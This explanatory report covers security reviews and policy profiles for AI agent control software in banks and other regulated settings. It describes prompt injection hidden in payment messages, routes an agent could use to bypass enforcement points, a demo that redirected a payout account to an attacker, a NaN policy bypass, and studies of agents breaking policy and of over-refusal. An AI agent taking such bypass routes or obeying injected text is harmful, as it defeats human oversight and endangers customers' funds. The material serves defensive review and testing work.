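# Independent security review and sector policy profiles for AI agents in regulated settings

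## What agent control software is and what a regulated setting demands

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by choosing and using tools, taking some steps without a person's approval. Unlike a chatbot that only explains a bank's fees, an agent can change a fee in the bank's records. Banks already run agents at some scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites BNY's report that 20,000 of its employees build agents on an internal platform, and DBS's use of agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 staff.

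Two conditions often come up before such an agent goes live in a bank, hospital or other regulated organisation. One is an independent security review of the control software, the software around the model that controls which actions may run, stores credentials, requests approvals and keeps records. The other is a policy profile, which puts the sector's rules into a form that software can check. Both conditions concern the control software more than the model.

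### The path of one tool call

Hsu and colleagues describe an agent that handles payment exceptions, which are payments that a bank's systems could not complete. The agent may read and analyse records, draft text and write to internal files, but it may not move money or contact a customer, and a person approves every material action. Suppose a €4,200 supplier payment is returned because two digits of the account number were swapped. The agent's model reads the rejection message and the customer's original instruction, finds the mismatch, and proposes writing the corrected number to the repair file.

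That proposal is a tool call, a request to run an operation in another system. The control software has received structured text from the model, but nothing has changed in the bank's records yet. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a design in which a request carries the agent's identity, the operation, the resource, the purpose, the context, the supporting evidence and the time. The model supplies only the intended operation and its context. Identity and evidence come from systems that the organisation controls, so a model cannot gain authority by describing itself as something else.

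A policy engine then compares the request with written rules and returns a decision. In Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' scheme, the decision is "deny" if any matching rule forbids the action, even if other rules permit it. Otherwise, the decision is "review" if a matching rule requires human review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches. All other requests get "allow". The Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published a comparable scheme, SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), in July 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* lists its engine's four outcomes as deny, escalate, auto-execute and observe.

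A payments clerk reviews the account-number correction. The clerk's approval has to cover only this call, or the clerk could approve one account number while the bank's system receives a different one. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) ties each approval to the exact stored values in the call and uses it up before the tool runs. The old approval no longer applies if the agent edits the content afterwards, or even if it recomputes an identical text.

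The next component is the enforcement point, where the call is blocked or allowed through. It has to stand between the agent and the credentials for the target system, since an agent that holds the password can bypass it. Shivakumar and colleagues deduct each call from the agent's quota before the tool runs, and a call that fails still counts. Counting failed calls makes sense because a call that seems to fail may have worked. If a payment times out, for example, an uncounted retry might pay the supplier twice. Good enforcement points also fail closed, which means they refuse an action when they cannot complete a check. In Tallam (2026), *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, an action proceeds only if every applicable control affirms it.

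The last step is to record the request, the rules that matched, the policy version, the approver and the result. Recording the policy version lets an auditor replay the decision under the rules in force that day. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues link the records with a hash, a short digital fingerprint, so that $h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, R_i)$, where $R_i$ is the $i$-th record. Changing an old record breaks every later link. An attacker with full control of the store could still rebuild the whole chain, so the bank needs to keep a checkpoint elsewhere.

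If the model had proposed to release the €4,200 itself, the policy engine would have denied the call and logged it.

### What the model, the software and the organisation can each guarantee

A model offers no strict guarantee. Training can make bad proposals rarer, but the model reads material written by strangers. That material can contain a prompt injection, which is text placed there so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In payment repair, the obvious place for one is the free-text field of a payment message, where a fraudster can write that the supplier has moved to a new account. Telling the model to ignore such text is not a reliable defense. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data, and the data can override it however carefully it is worded.

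Even if a model never fell for any of this, the deployment could still be unfit for use. A deployment is one agent as configured and run by one organisation, including its model, tools, credentials, policies and environment. The organisation chooses most of these. Hsu and colleagues point out that the same product poses a different risk with read-only credentials in a test environment than with production credentials. They accept that a vendor's test results can inform a claim about a deployment but never replace it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues add that a model can resist an attack and still request something its organisation does not permit.

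Some field evidence supports this. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a deployment of agents to automate customer identity checks for a consumer credit product. Internal audit, not adversarial testing, found the most consequential failures. An outdated policy had stayed in the agents' document store, so customers went through verification they no longer needed. Tool calls were logged, but nobody could trace the logs to the cases they belonged to. Neither failure required an attacker or a misbehaving model. This is one deployment, described by people who worked on it, so it does not show how common such failures are.

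Control software can offer a firmer guarantee. If every call passes through the software, a call that breaks a written rule will not run. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy. It checks that an approval exists, but cannot check whether the approver judged well. It also relies on the sources that the organisation has designated as trusted. A bank might require every new account number to match its supplier directory, but if a fraudster has already altered the directory, the wrong number passes. Tallam observes that each step can be permissible while the steps together amount to something no one authorised, such as reading a confidential file and later sending a message outside the organisation. A policy engine that checks each request in isolation will miss this.

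The remaining controls are the organisation's procedures. People decide what the rules should be, appoint the approvers and answer for the outcome, but they cannot watch every call, and their attention fades. Hsu and colleagues therefore classify a deployment by its approval logs rather than its settings. If the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its configuration suggests. To measure this, they suggest adding harmless but wrong proposals to the queue, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

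### The reference monitor

Keeping the decision in separate software is an old idea. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it feared a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's solution, a component called the reference monitor. Each time a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do.

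The study attached three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with the monitor. If an attacker can alter it, its checks are worthless.
- The system always invokes it. If the system suspends the monitor for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It is small enough to verify. Without that, no one can know that it works correctly in all cases. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) equates this with being capable of proof.

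The demand for smallness came partly from a distrust of break-in tests. Hired attackers who break in have found a flaw, but Anderson argued that if they fail, the system's security is still unknown.

A commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, met none of these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system switched that check off when it handled input and output for the user, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it repeatedly.

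*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) adapts the monitor to agents as a repeating cycle. The monitor suspends a tool call and works out the state the call would produce. It then either blocks the call and returns feedback to the agent, or lets the tool run and commits the new state. Meeting Anderson's requirements is harder than this description suggests.

To resist tampering, the monitor has to sit outside the model. Using a second model as the monitor only partly solves this problem because, as *Ring-0 by Default* notes, that model still receives text that the agent controls. Ensuring that the monitor checks every action is harder still. According to *Kairos* (2026), a monitor at the layer where the agent calls its tools sees only the actions that the agent declares. If the payment-repair agent can run a script, this monitor will miss the script's network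 traffic, which is not a declared call. *Kairos* therefore describes a monitor on the host machine that every input and output event must pass through. Even with better coverage, the monitor must determine whether a given action is authorised, which often depends on where the data came from and what the person intended. A monitor that can only allow or block actions will block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

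Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of their monitor in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies or the Lean compiler, so users have to trust both.

Anderson also listed the concept's assumptions, including that every user can be reliably identified. Even this assumption is unreliable for agents. The identity system in Guda and colleagues' deployment was designed for human employees with job descriptions, and the agents ended up using production accounts with far more permissions than any one task needed.

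### What makes a setting regulated

Auditors in consumer finance recorded those accounts with excessive access as adverse findings even though no attack had occurred, whereas an ordinary company would have treated them as a security weakness to fix when time allowed. A setting is regulated, in the sense that matters for agents, when an organisation owes legal duties to people outside it, a supervisor can demand its records, named people are accountable for what it does, and breaching those duties brings penalties.

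The duties change what counts as harm. A person refused credit in the United States, for instance, has a right to reasons that accurately describe what the lender considered. Guda and colleagues consider a case where an injected value alters the outcome without being noticed. The lender then sends inaccurate reasons and breaches its duty to the applicant, even if nothing else goes wrong. The lender must therefore be able to find and correct the affected decisions afterwards, even if it blocks most attacks.

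Records therefore have to do more than help engineers debug. Guda and colleagues had to determine whether they could use a single case number to reconstruct which factors drove an applicant's result and confirm that every policy applied was the current approved version. None of the agent frameworks in their deployment produced such a record on its own. When several agents shared a case, the team had to treat the messages between agents, rather than the model calls, as the main unit of evidence.

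People must be accountable for what an agent does in a regulated setting. Hsu and colleagues require a named owner to sign the claim about what a deployment may do, and the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it. An operator can be penalized solely because a record is missing or no one is overseeing the system, even if the agent decided every case correctly.

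### Three senses of "prerequisite"

A review or a profile can be a "prerequisite" for going live in three senses, and the consequences of ignoring it differ greatly among them.

A requirement can be a legal condition, which no one inside the organisation can waive. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, for the systems and dates to which it applies. A requirement can also be a supervisor's expectation, which no statute names but examiners will ask about. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's draft guidelines on AI risk management cover AI agents, and Ang and Samynathan (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, describe them as setting out supervisory expectations. Or a requirement can be the organisation's own rule. In Hsu and colleagues' example, a bank's committee has decided that no agent moves funds autonomously, and it could decide otherwise next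 year.

SAFR comes from a supervisor and reads like a specification, but according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not predict either. In the United States, the bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes agents and refers banks to their general risk management. A US bank that requires both an outside review and a policy profile therefore cannot cite that guidance as the source of the requirement.

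### The two conditions defined

An independent security review is an assessment of a deployment's control software by people who did not build it and do not gain from a favourable result. The reviewers check, among other things, whether any path bypasses the enforcement point. Their findings carry an assurance level, a grade for how strong and independent the evidence is; a bank's signed statement about its own agent ranks below tests run by an outside assessor. Some findings are floors, pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. For the payment-repair agent, a sensible floor would be that it has no way to release money, however accurate its corrections are. The result holds only for the configuration the reviewers saw. A new model, a new tool or a wider credential is an invalidation trigger, a change that cancels the approval or requires a retest. In Hsu and colleagues'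 example, a new model version from the vendor suspends the agent's assurance record until someone retests the deployment.

A policy profile is a versioned set of machine-readable rules, limits, approvals and record-keeping duties for one sector or use. For the same agent, it might permit a corrected account number only when the number comes from the customer's instruction or a verified directory, require a clerk's approval, forbid any release of funds, and specify what the record must contain. It differs from the Agent Reliability Profile that Hsu and colleagues propose, which documents a claim about one deployment and the evidence for it. SAFR's nearest equivalent is its controls repository, a rulebook that draws on company policy, regulation, product rules and customers' mandates, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's summary. A policy profile contains decisions that people have already made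 about what the law requires, so if a bank's lawyers misread a rule, the policy engine will apply their misreading to every payment. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues say that their software does not determine whether an organisation complies with the law.

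## What an independent security review examines

In an independent review, the reviewers first read design documents, source code, configuration files and account lists to establish whether the control software stands between the agent and everything the agent can change. They run small checks as they go, but full attack testing is a separate job. It comes after the reading because testers can't search for a way around the enforcement point until they know which routes exist.

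*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes control software for agents that manage computing infrastructure. Its developers published the code, the tests and a list of what they had not tested, so an outsider can work through most of a review of the system, though the evidence still comes from the developers themselves.

### How KedgeFlow controls an action

A typical task for such an agent is draining a server, or taking it out of active service. Three failures worried He and Yu. An agent with approval to drain a test server could change the target to a production database server and present the same approval. Two tasks could use the same approval at the same time. If a response got lost, the agent might repeat a change that had already happened.

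In KedgeFlow, each approval produces a signed grant that names the action, the target and the exact parameters. The grant draws on a single-use allowance, and a shared database called the authority store records whether that allowance has been used. A gateway serves as the enforcement point. It compares the agent's request with the grant and then marks the allowance as used in one indivisible step, so if two requests for the same allowance arrive together, only one can succeed. In the developers' tests, there were 6,560 competing attempts to use 82 allowances, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance.

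The gateway then calls the credential broker, which exchanges the caller's credential for one that works only on the target. The agent never receives this second credential. The gateway checks again that the policy is current, then sends the request.

The target applies the last control. While making the change, it compares the version number in the request with the current one and refuses if they differ, for example because someone reconfigured the server after the approval. This is what He and Yu call Level A. At Level B, the software checks just before sending the request, so the server can still change before the request takes effect. At Level C, the software only observes the result afterwards. Reviewers have to assign a level to each action separately, because a single product can offer Level A for one action and Level C for another.

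### Scope and exact configuration

The reviewers and the organisation must first agree on which deployment and which of its actions the review covers, and which version of each part is running. The evidence is a set of identifiers that would let someone else rebuild the same system. KedgeFlow's published files include the source revision, the exact version of every software dependency, and hashes that show whether a file has changed.

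Erik P proposed that the software enforce this, writing as an individual to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The organisation would compute a fingerprint of the approved model, the software around it, the list of tools and the settings. If the running system no longer matched, it would automatically lose its authorisation for high-impact actions, so the invalidation trigger would not depend on someone reporting the change.

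A common defect is a claim that names a product but not its configuration. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. In the Python version of LangGraph, cancelling a run stopped a tool written as an asynchronous function, but the same tool still took effect if it ran on a separate thread. In the JavaScript version, even the asynchronous tool took effect after the cancellation. The claim "We use LangGraph and can cancel a run" may therefore be true or false depending on the language version and how the tool runs.

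A control can also be documented but never switched on. Hsu and colleagues list this among the problems that testing should reveal, along with permissions broader than the organisation's policy allows.

### Every route to a change

The reviewers next ask how the agent could change something, including in ways nobody intended. He and Yu list direct programming interfaces, shell access, remote sessions, subagents, administrative tools and tokens inherited from another process. Reviewers can search at each enforcement layer in Tallam's architecture: the network, identities, the machines the agent runs on, and the data. For the payment-repair agent, they would find out which hosts it can reach, which accounts it can act under, whether it can run scripts, and which files and databases it can write to.

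The inventory has to come from the system itself, because documentation usually covers only the intended paths. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system that checks agents' actions. Son first claimed that it covered 100% of 123 paths, but withdrew the claim after a rebuilt inventory listed 59 paths, six of which reached real resources without being checked. All 20 registered tools were checked. The six gaps were among the system calls, the low-level requests a program makes to the operating system, so a reviewer who examined only the tools would have missed them.

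Reviewers also need to match each route to the place where the organisation enforces its rules. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed open specification, describes four such places: a gateway for tool traffic, code inside the agent's own software, the operating system's kernel, and an integration by the vendor. Each requires the organisation to trust different things. Code inside the agent's software, for instance, protects nothing if the agent can run another program that doesn't contain it.

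An organisation that cannot list its agent's tools cannot finish this step, and so cannot finish the review. The review tests whether every change passes the enforcement point, and successful checks on forty known tools cannot establish that if there may be a forty-first. The same problem affects floors, since nobody can confirm that the payment-repair agent has no way to release money until they know everything it can do. The organisation also has no list to compare against next month, so a new tool will not trigger a retest.

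A good policy engine refuses unknown tools by default. This helps because models sometimes call tools that don't exist. Khan excluded 117 of 1,000 runs with Llama 3.3 70B because the model had invented tool names. But a default refusal covers only the calls that reach the policy engine. A sensible fallback is to work out everything the agent's credentials permit, though this is a harder way to produce the missing list.

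Some organisations may not know which agents they run. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). It calls for a registry of authorised agents that operators regularly compare with the agents actually running.

### Credentials and ways around the enforcement point

For each route, the reviewers find out who holds the credential and whether the agent could use it directly. They need a list of accounts that shows what each one may do and which processes can read its password or key. Then they try to reach the target from the agent's environment without going through the enforcement point.

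He and Yu made three such attempts. The target rejected a caller that had a valid identity but no credential from the broker, and a caller without a certificate could not connect. These refusals were real, but the test code had access to the credential. Nobody checked whether the operating system would keep the credential from an agent on the same machine, or what someone who stole it could do with it.

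The usual defect is an account with too many permissions, as in Guda and colleagues' deployment. The organisation has to show auditors that an agent could not have exceeded its mandate, which a clean log cannot establish. Guda and colleagues proved that their audit check is complete, but the proof assumes that the tool layer is the only path to outside services, which would be false if a forgotten password gave the agent another.

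### Who can change the policies

Reviewers then examine the control software, starting with who can change its rules. They check write permissions on the policy store, the history of changes, and the source of every value a rule uses. The source of these values is easy to overlook, but a payment-repair agent that can edit the supplier directory can get its own mistake approved without changing the rule.

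*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) requires that no part of a policy come from a model's output at any stage. This would forbid using a language model to draft policies, even offline. Many organisations will find this too strict, but a reviewer can at least ask which policy values came from a model and who checked them.

Tight control over changes also slows them down. Guda and colleagues required a person to sign off each policy before the agents could use it, and the delay left an outdated policy in force. Reviewers should therefore check who can make changes and measure how long an approved change takes to reach the agent.

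KedgeFlow does not yet have a service for administering policies, and it cannot compensate for bad ones. When He and Yu deliberately loaded an overly permissive policy, an undesirable drain passed every check and went ahead.

### Whether an approval covers the exact action

An approval is only useful if it applies to one specific call and the action waits for it. To test whether an approval is tied to one call, a reviewer can approve a request, change one value and submit it again. He and Yu tried this with both the target and the parameters, and the gateway refused each altered request before using up the allowance. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, calculate what a risky action would affect before anyone approves it, then tie that result to the request with a hash, so approval to delete record 123 does not carry over to record 124.

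Mellafe Zuvic read the source code of three popular agent frameworks: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain ran a call that switched a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, because the call was well formed and used a permitted tool.

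An approval rule can also miss actions it should cover if it is tied to an action's name instead of its effect. Tallam describes a rule that requires approval to send external email. An agent that achieves the same effect through a differently named action never triggers it. Tying the approval to the underlying capability, in this case sending data outside the organisation, makes the rule cover both actions.

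The timing of approvals is harder to get right. In all five of the frameworks Khan tested that can pause for approval, if one step contains both an approval request and another action with real effects, the pause stops only the branch containing the request. The other action runs while the approver is still deciding, so a rejection comes too late to stop it. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph and found that all 577 actions scheduled alongside an approval request ran during the pause. Khan accepts that some of this may be deliberate design, but an operator who clicks "reject" will reasonably assume that nothing has happened. In more realistic tasks the models mostly made their changes one at a time, which hides the problem. Reviewers have to examine how the framework schedules its steps, because weeks of smooth operation are poor evidence that the problem is absent.

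### What happens when a check gets no answer

Control software depends on databases and networks that sometimes fail. Reviewers look up how each agent is set to behave when that happens, then stop each component in turn to see whether the agent behaves that way.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) examines Oathpost, a product that checks agents' tool calls. Oathpost's documentation recommends failing closed wherever a policy must hold, but the default setting fails open. If the policy engine does not answer, the call runs and the software records that it was unchecked. The engine also rejects requests once a worker process is handling 64 at a time, and the agent's side treats a rejection like an outage, so a burst of traffic could let calls through unchecked under the default setting. If the store of usage counters fails, the engine treats the counters as zero and rate limits stop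 working, unless the agent's role is set to enforce policy and fail closed.

With the stricter setting, no call ran without a recorded approval, even when Shaw crashed the database, the policy engine and the counter store while calls were running.

A small coding error can have the same effect as a bad setting. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's own policy engine, ScopeGate, blocked a payment if its amount was greater than a ceiling. Any greater-than comparison with NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", is false, so a payment with an amount of NaN passed. The corrected version accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

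If a request times out after it has been sent, the change may or may not have happened. KedgeFlow reports the outcome as unknown and still counts the allowance as used. In one test, the target made the change and then returned an error, and the gateway refused the agent's second attempt. Someone then has to find out what happened, and He and Yu accept that some cases may stay unresolved indefinitely. For payments, that seems the right tradeoff because an investigation usually costs less than paying twice.

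### Whether revocation works

Organisations often say they can withdraw an agent's permission at any time. Reviewers should test what can still happen afterwards by withdrawing permission at several stages of a call and recording which changes still occur.

In KedgeFlow, a revocation blocks any request that the gateway has not yet cleared for sending, but it cannot recall one already on its way. The current version also cannot revoke grants individually. Backups pose a less obvious danger, according to He and Yu, because restoring an old copy of the authority store would make used allowances valid again. A reviewer should therefore read the recovery procedure as well as the code.

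Cancelling a run is also unreliable. In each of the six frameworks, Khan found at least one setup in which a tool took effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled.

### Whether the logs are complete

A hash chain exposes changes to old records but not the loss of the newest ones, because the shorter chain that remains still verifies. Shaw demonstrated this by setting a database to confirm each record before saving it to disk, then crashing the database. Over five runs, it lost seven decisions that the agent's side had already received, and every chain still passed verification.

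Shaw found the losses by numbering each request, keeping a separate list of the answers received, and comparing that list with the log. Reviewers can do the same. When Oathpost saved each record to disk before answering, Shaw found no missing records in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests. But this setting slows the server, which gives developers a reason to avoid it. Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and one customer's log could sustain a median of only 58.5 decisions per second on the laptop Shaw used.

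An auditor can misread even a complete log. In the same runs, 287 recorded decisions never reached the agent's side, and another 4,548 arrived after the agent had stopped waiting. An agent set to fail closed would not have acted on any of these decisions, so an auditor who reads every recorded approval as a completed payment will count payments that never happened. Guda and colleagues describe a procedure that avoids this by writing one record before the tool runs and another after it finishes.

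### What KedgeFlow's developers did not test

All 58 of KedgeFlow's tests pass. He and Yu nevertheless list a good deal that remains open:

- **Failures.** The evaluation ran on one workstation, including all three copies of the authority store. Nobody crashed a copy or cut the connection between them. The developers found five moments at which a crash could leave an action's status unclear, but they found them by reading the code and did not try them out.
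- **Routes.** The three direct attempts on the target are the only evidence that agents cannot bypass the gateway.
- **The target.** It was a simple stand-in that always checked version numbers correctly. Real databases and cloud services may not.
- **Approvals and attacks.** Scripts played the part of the approval system and of the compromised agent. No language model took part.

The evidence on the routes requests can take is the weakest relative to how much depends on it. He and Yu prove that an allowance works only once and that every request sent matches a valid grant, but both proofs assume that no request bypasses the gateway. A hospital that adopted KedgeFlow could reuse the tests of exact matching, but it would have to inventory its own routes.

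KedgeFlow's design also has a gap that more testing would not close, because it controls each action separately and does not yet coordinate them. Suppose a service has three servers and needs at least two running. Two agents each get approval to drain a different server, and each approval is reasonable when given. If both agents go ahead, the service fails.

### Prototype and production versions of a control

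A control in a prototype can do much less than a control with the same name in a finished product. Zhu and Wang's prototype turns each user request into a short-lived certificate that states what the request justifies, then checks the agent's calls against that certificate. Unusually, they list the protections they tested separately from what a production system would still need.

| Control | Prototype | Production |
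|---|---|---|
| Revoking a certificate | Held in memory | Stored permanently, and survives a crash |
| Audit log | Hash chain on the same system | Signed, or anchored outside the system |
| Rate limits and reuse of old requests | Tested in one process | Tested across several machines, with simultaneous requests |
| Expiry | After a set time | Also after a number of turns or a completed action |
| Policy version | Certificate not tied to it | Certificate tied to it |
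| Description of each tool's effects | Taken as given | Tested against what the tool does |

A vendor with the prototype could truthfully answer "yes" to a questionnaire about revocation, tamper-evident logs and rate limits. To find the differences, the reviewer has to ask where the software keeps its data and what happens when it runs on two servers. For example, if a bank runs its policy engine on several machines, a revocation held in one machine's memory may never reach the others.

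### The contents of a usable report

People who were not present at the review will rely on the report, often months later, to decide whether an agent may go live or stay live. They need five things from it.

- **Scope.** The deployment, the actions and the routes that the reviewers examined, with the full inventory attached. For the payment-repair agent, this includes the payment-release system, even though the agent should never reach it.
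- **Configuration identifiers.** The model version, code revision, tool list, policy version, settings and account permissions, so that a reader can compare them with the running system.
- **Findings by severity.** Khan offers a workable order. Defects that defeat an approval on an irreversible action come highest, then actions that run twice, then single actions that finish after a cancellation or timeout. A broken floor, such as an account that can release money, decides the outcome even if nobody has ever used the permission.
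- **Exclusions.** Whatever the reviewers did not examine, and why. The list of untested assumptions in KedgeFlow is a good model because it is specific. "Three bypass attempts, one machine" tells a reader far more than a general warning that testing has limits.
- **Retest results.** For each defect that the organisation has fixed, the check that originally failed, the new version, and the outcome when the reviewers repeated the check. After fixing the NaN error, Mellafe Zuvic ran 48 attempts to get past the policy engine, named the exact code version, and reported that none succeeded.

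## How the control software is tested

Once reviewers know which routes lead to a change, testers check how the control software responds when an agent uses them. They can start without the model, by sending scripted tool calls directly to the policy engine and the enforcement point. This software is usually deterministic, meaning that the same input in the same state always produces the same decision, so testers can learn a lot from one run per case. Then they test the whole deployment. These tests are slower and their results are harder to interpret, because the model's output may differ each time it is given the same payment.

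### Building the test plan

A test plan lists situations and, for each one, the result that counts as a pass. Testers should write down the passing result before the first run, or they may talk themselves into accepting whatever happens. A plan for the payment-repair agent might include these cases:

| Test | Situation | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal task | Two digits are swapped, and the customer's instruction has the right number | The agent proposes the correction, a clerk approves it, and the file changes once |
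| Edge of scope | The right number appears only in the verified directory | Same as above |
| Beyond scope | The agent asks to release the payment | The policy engine denies the call and logs it |
| Hostile content | The payment message contains a prompt injection | The attacker's number never reaches the file, and the real repair can still go ahead |
| Tool failure | The file server stops answering after it receives the change | The record says "unknown", and nothing sends the change again |
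| Delayed approval | The clerk approves after the customer has sent a new instruction | The enforcement point refuses the old approval |
| Recovery | The agent's machine crashes halfway through | The payment stays in the queue, unchanged, and a clerk gets an alert |

Testing control software on normal tasks is as important as testing it on attacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a mechanism that denies everything scores perfectly on blocked attacks, and that studies almost always omit the rate of false denials. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes another tool-call monitor, whose developers tested it on a public set of 97 normal tasks and 949 attacked ones, including banking tasks. They counted how many normal tasks the agent completed, how many it still completed under attack, and how often the attacker's action went through.

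Paired test cases also show whether a system refuses too much. Each pair in *SudoBench* (2026) has one case where the agent is authorized to take an action and one where it is not. A model passes a pair only if it acts in the first case and refrains in the second, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

Testers should also vary what the agent has seen before each case. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which small models saw one correctly handled case before facing a restricted item. For one model, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. When asked for a verdict before each call, most of the models wrote that the restricted item was allowed. A test plan that starts every run with an empty history would miss this effect, which matters for a payment-repair agent because its history will contain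 many correctly handled cases.

Hsu and colleagues derive tests from what the organisation claims about its agent. A claim about where the agent works fails if the agent keeps acting outside that area. For an agent that handles supplier payments, a tester might add a salary payment to the queue and check whether the agent stops. Hsu and colleagues also require an agent that acts without approvals to have a tested safe state to fall back to. For agents that pass difficult cases to a person, they identify the handoff as the risk, so it makes sense to test what happens when that person is unavailable.

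### How many clean runs are enough

One clean run is weak evidence of how a model will behave, because its behaviour can vary between runs. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports tests of 15 models on eight attack scenarios, with five runs of each at different temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). A model failed a scenario if it attempted the dangerous call in at least one of the five runs. This method is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often a model makes the dangerous call. A model that makes it 10% of the time would still pass all five runs about 59% of the time. Repeat runs are needed even at temperature zero, because rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server can still change the output.

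To get a rate, suppose that the agent breaks a rule with probability $p$ on each run. The chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. If each run stands for one action, a bank whose agent takes 10,000 actions cannot rule out 100 violations. The bank would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

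Published tests are often much smaller than that. Zhu and Wang saw no completed unsafe actions in 198 trials, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the rate of such actions. A subset of 24 trials also had none, but that subset alone supports a weaker bound of about 12%.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume independent runs. Running 60 tasks five times each does not give 300 independent runs, because all five runs of a task omit the same conditions. The count also restarts after a change. If a bank fixes a defect after run 250 and stops at run 300, it has only 50 clean runs of the current version, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate.

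The bigger problem is that the calculation treats the tests as a random sample of what the agent will meet, but attackers don't choose their inputs at random. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding within 300 attempts, and can then reuse whatever worked. An attacker who knows the defence can also search for an input that no tester thought of. The error in Mellafe Zuvic's policy engine was of this kind, since a random sample of payments would never include an amount that is not a number.

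Human attackers who adapt to the defence provide a better test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, describes competitions in which participants develop new attacks against models and their defences. Successful attacks reveal flaws, but failed ones don't prove there are none, a limitation Anderson identified in 1972. So a minimum requirement such as "the agent cannot release money" should be enforced by giving the agent no account that can do so, with tests used to check that design.

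### Measuring reliability

Most accidents need no attacker. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency.** Whether the agent gets the same outcome on repeated runs, takes similar steps in a similar order, and uses similar resources.
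- **Robustness.** Whether it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability.** Whether its stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- **Safety.** How often it breaks a constraint, and how severe the violations are.

Outcome consistency is measured by running each task several times, taking the success rate $\hat{p}$, computing $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ and averaging over the tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability. A bank should therefore never read the score without the success rate beside it.

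The safety score is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, so an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall average and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint, much like a floor.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed the tools' formats, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing. Over that period, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the general ones, even as accuracy rose. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. Across runs, they tended to choose the same kinds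 of action but in a different order. Most coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. Newer models broke fewer constraints, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The results on confidence may matter most for the payment-repair agent, because a bank might want to send only the doubtful corrections to a clerk. Stated confidence now matches average accuracy better than before, but on the general tasks it was no better at distinguishing the newer models' wrong answers from their right ones. A bank that uses the model's confidence to decide which corrections a clerk sees should separately test how well it identifies the wrong ones.

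The study is limited to two sets of tasks and one agent design for each. It relied on a language model to judge violations and did not test adversarial attacks. It also measures the agent more than the control software. The results show what kinds of proposals the software will have to handle, and they give no reason to expect that a newer model will make the software unnecessary.

### What a deterministic layer adds

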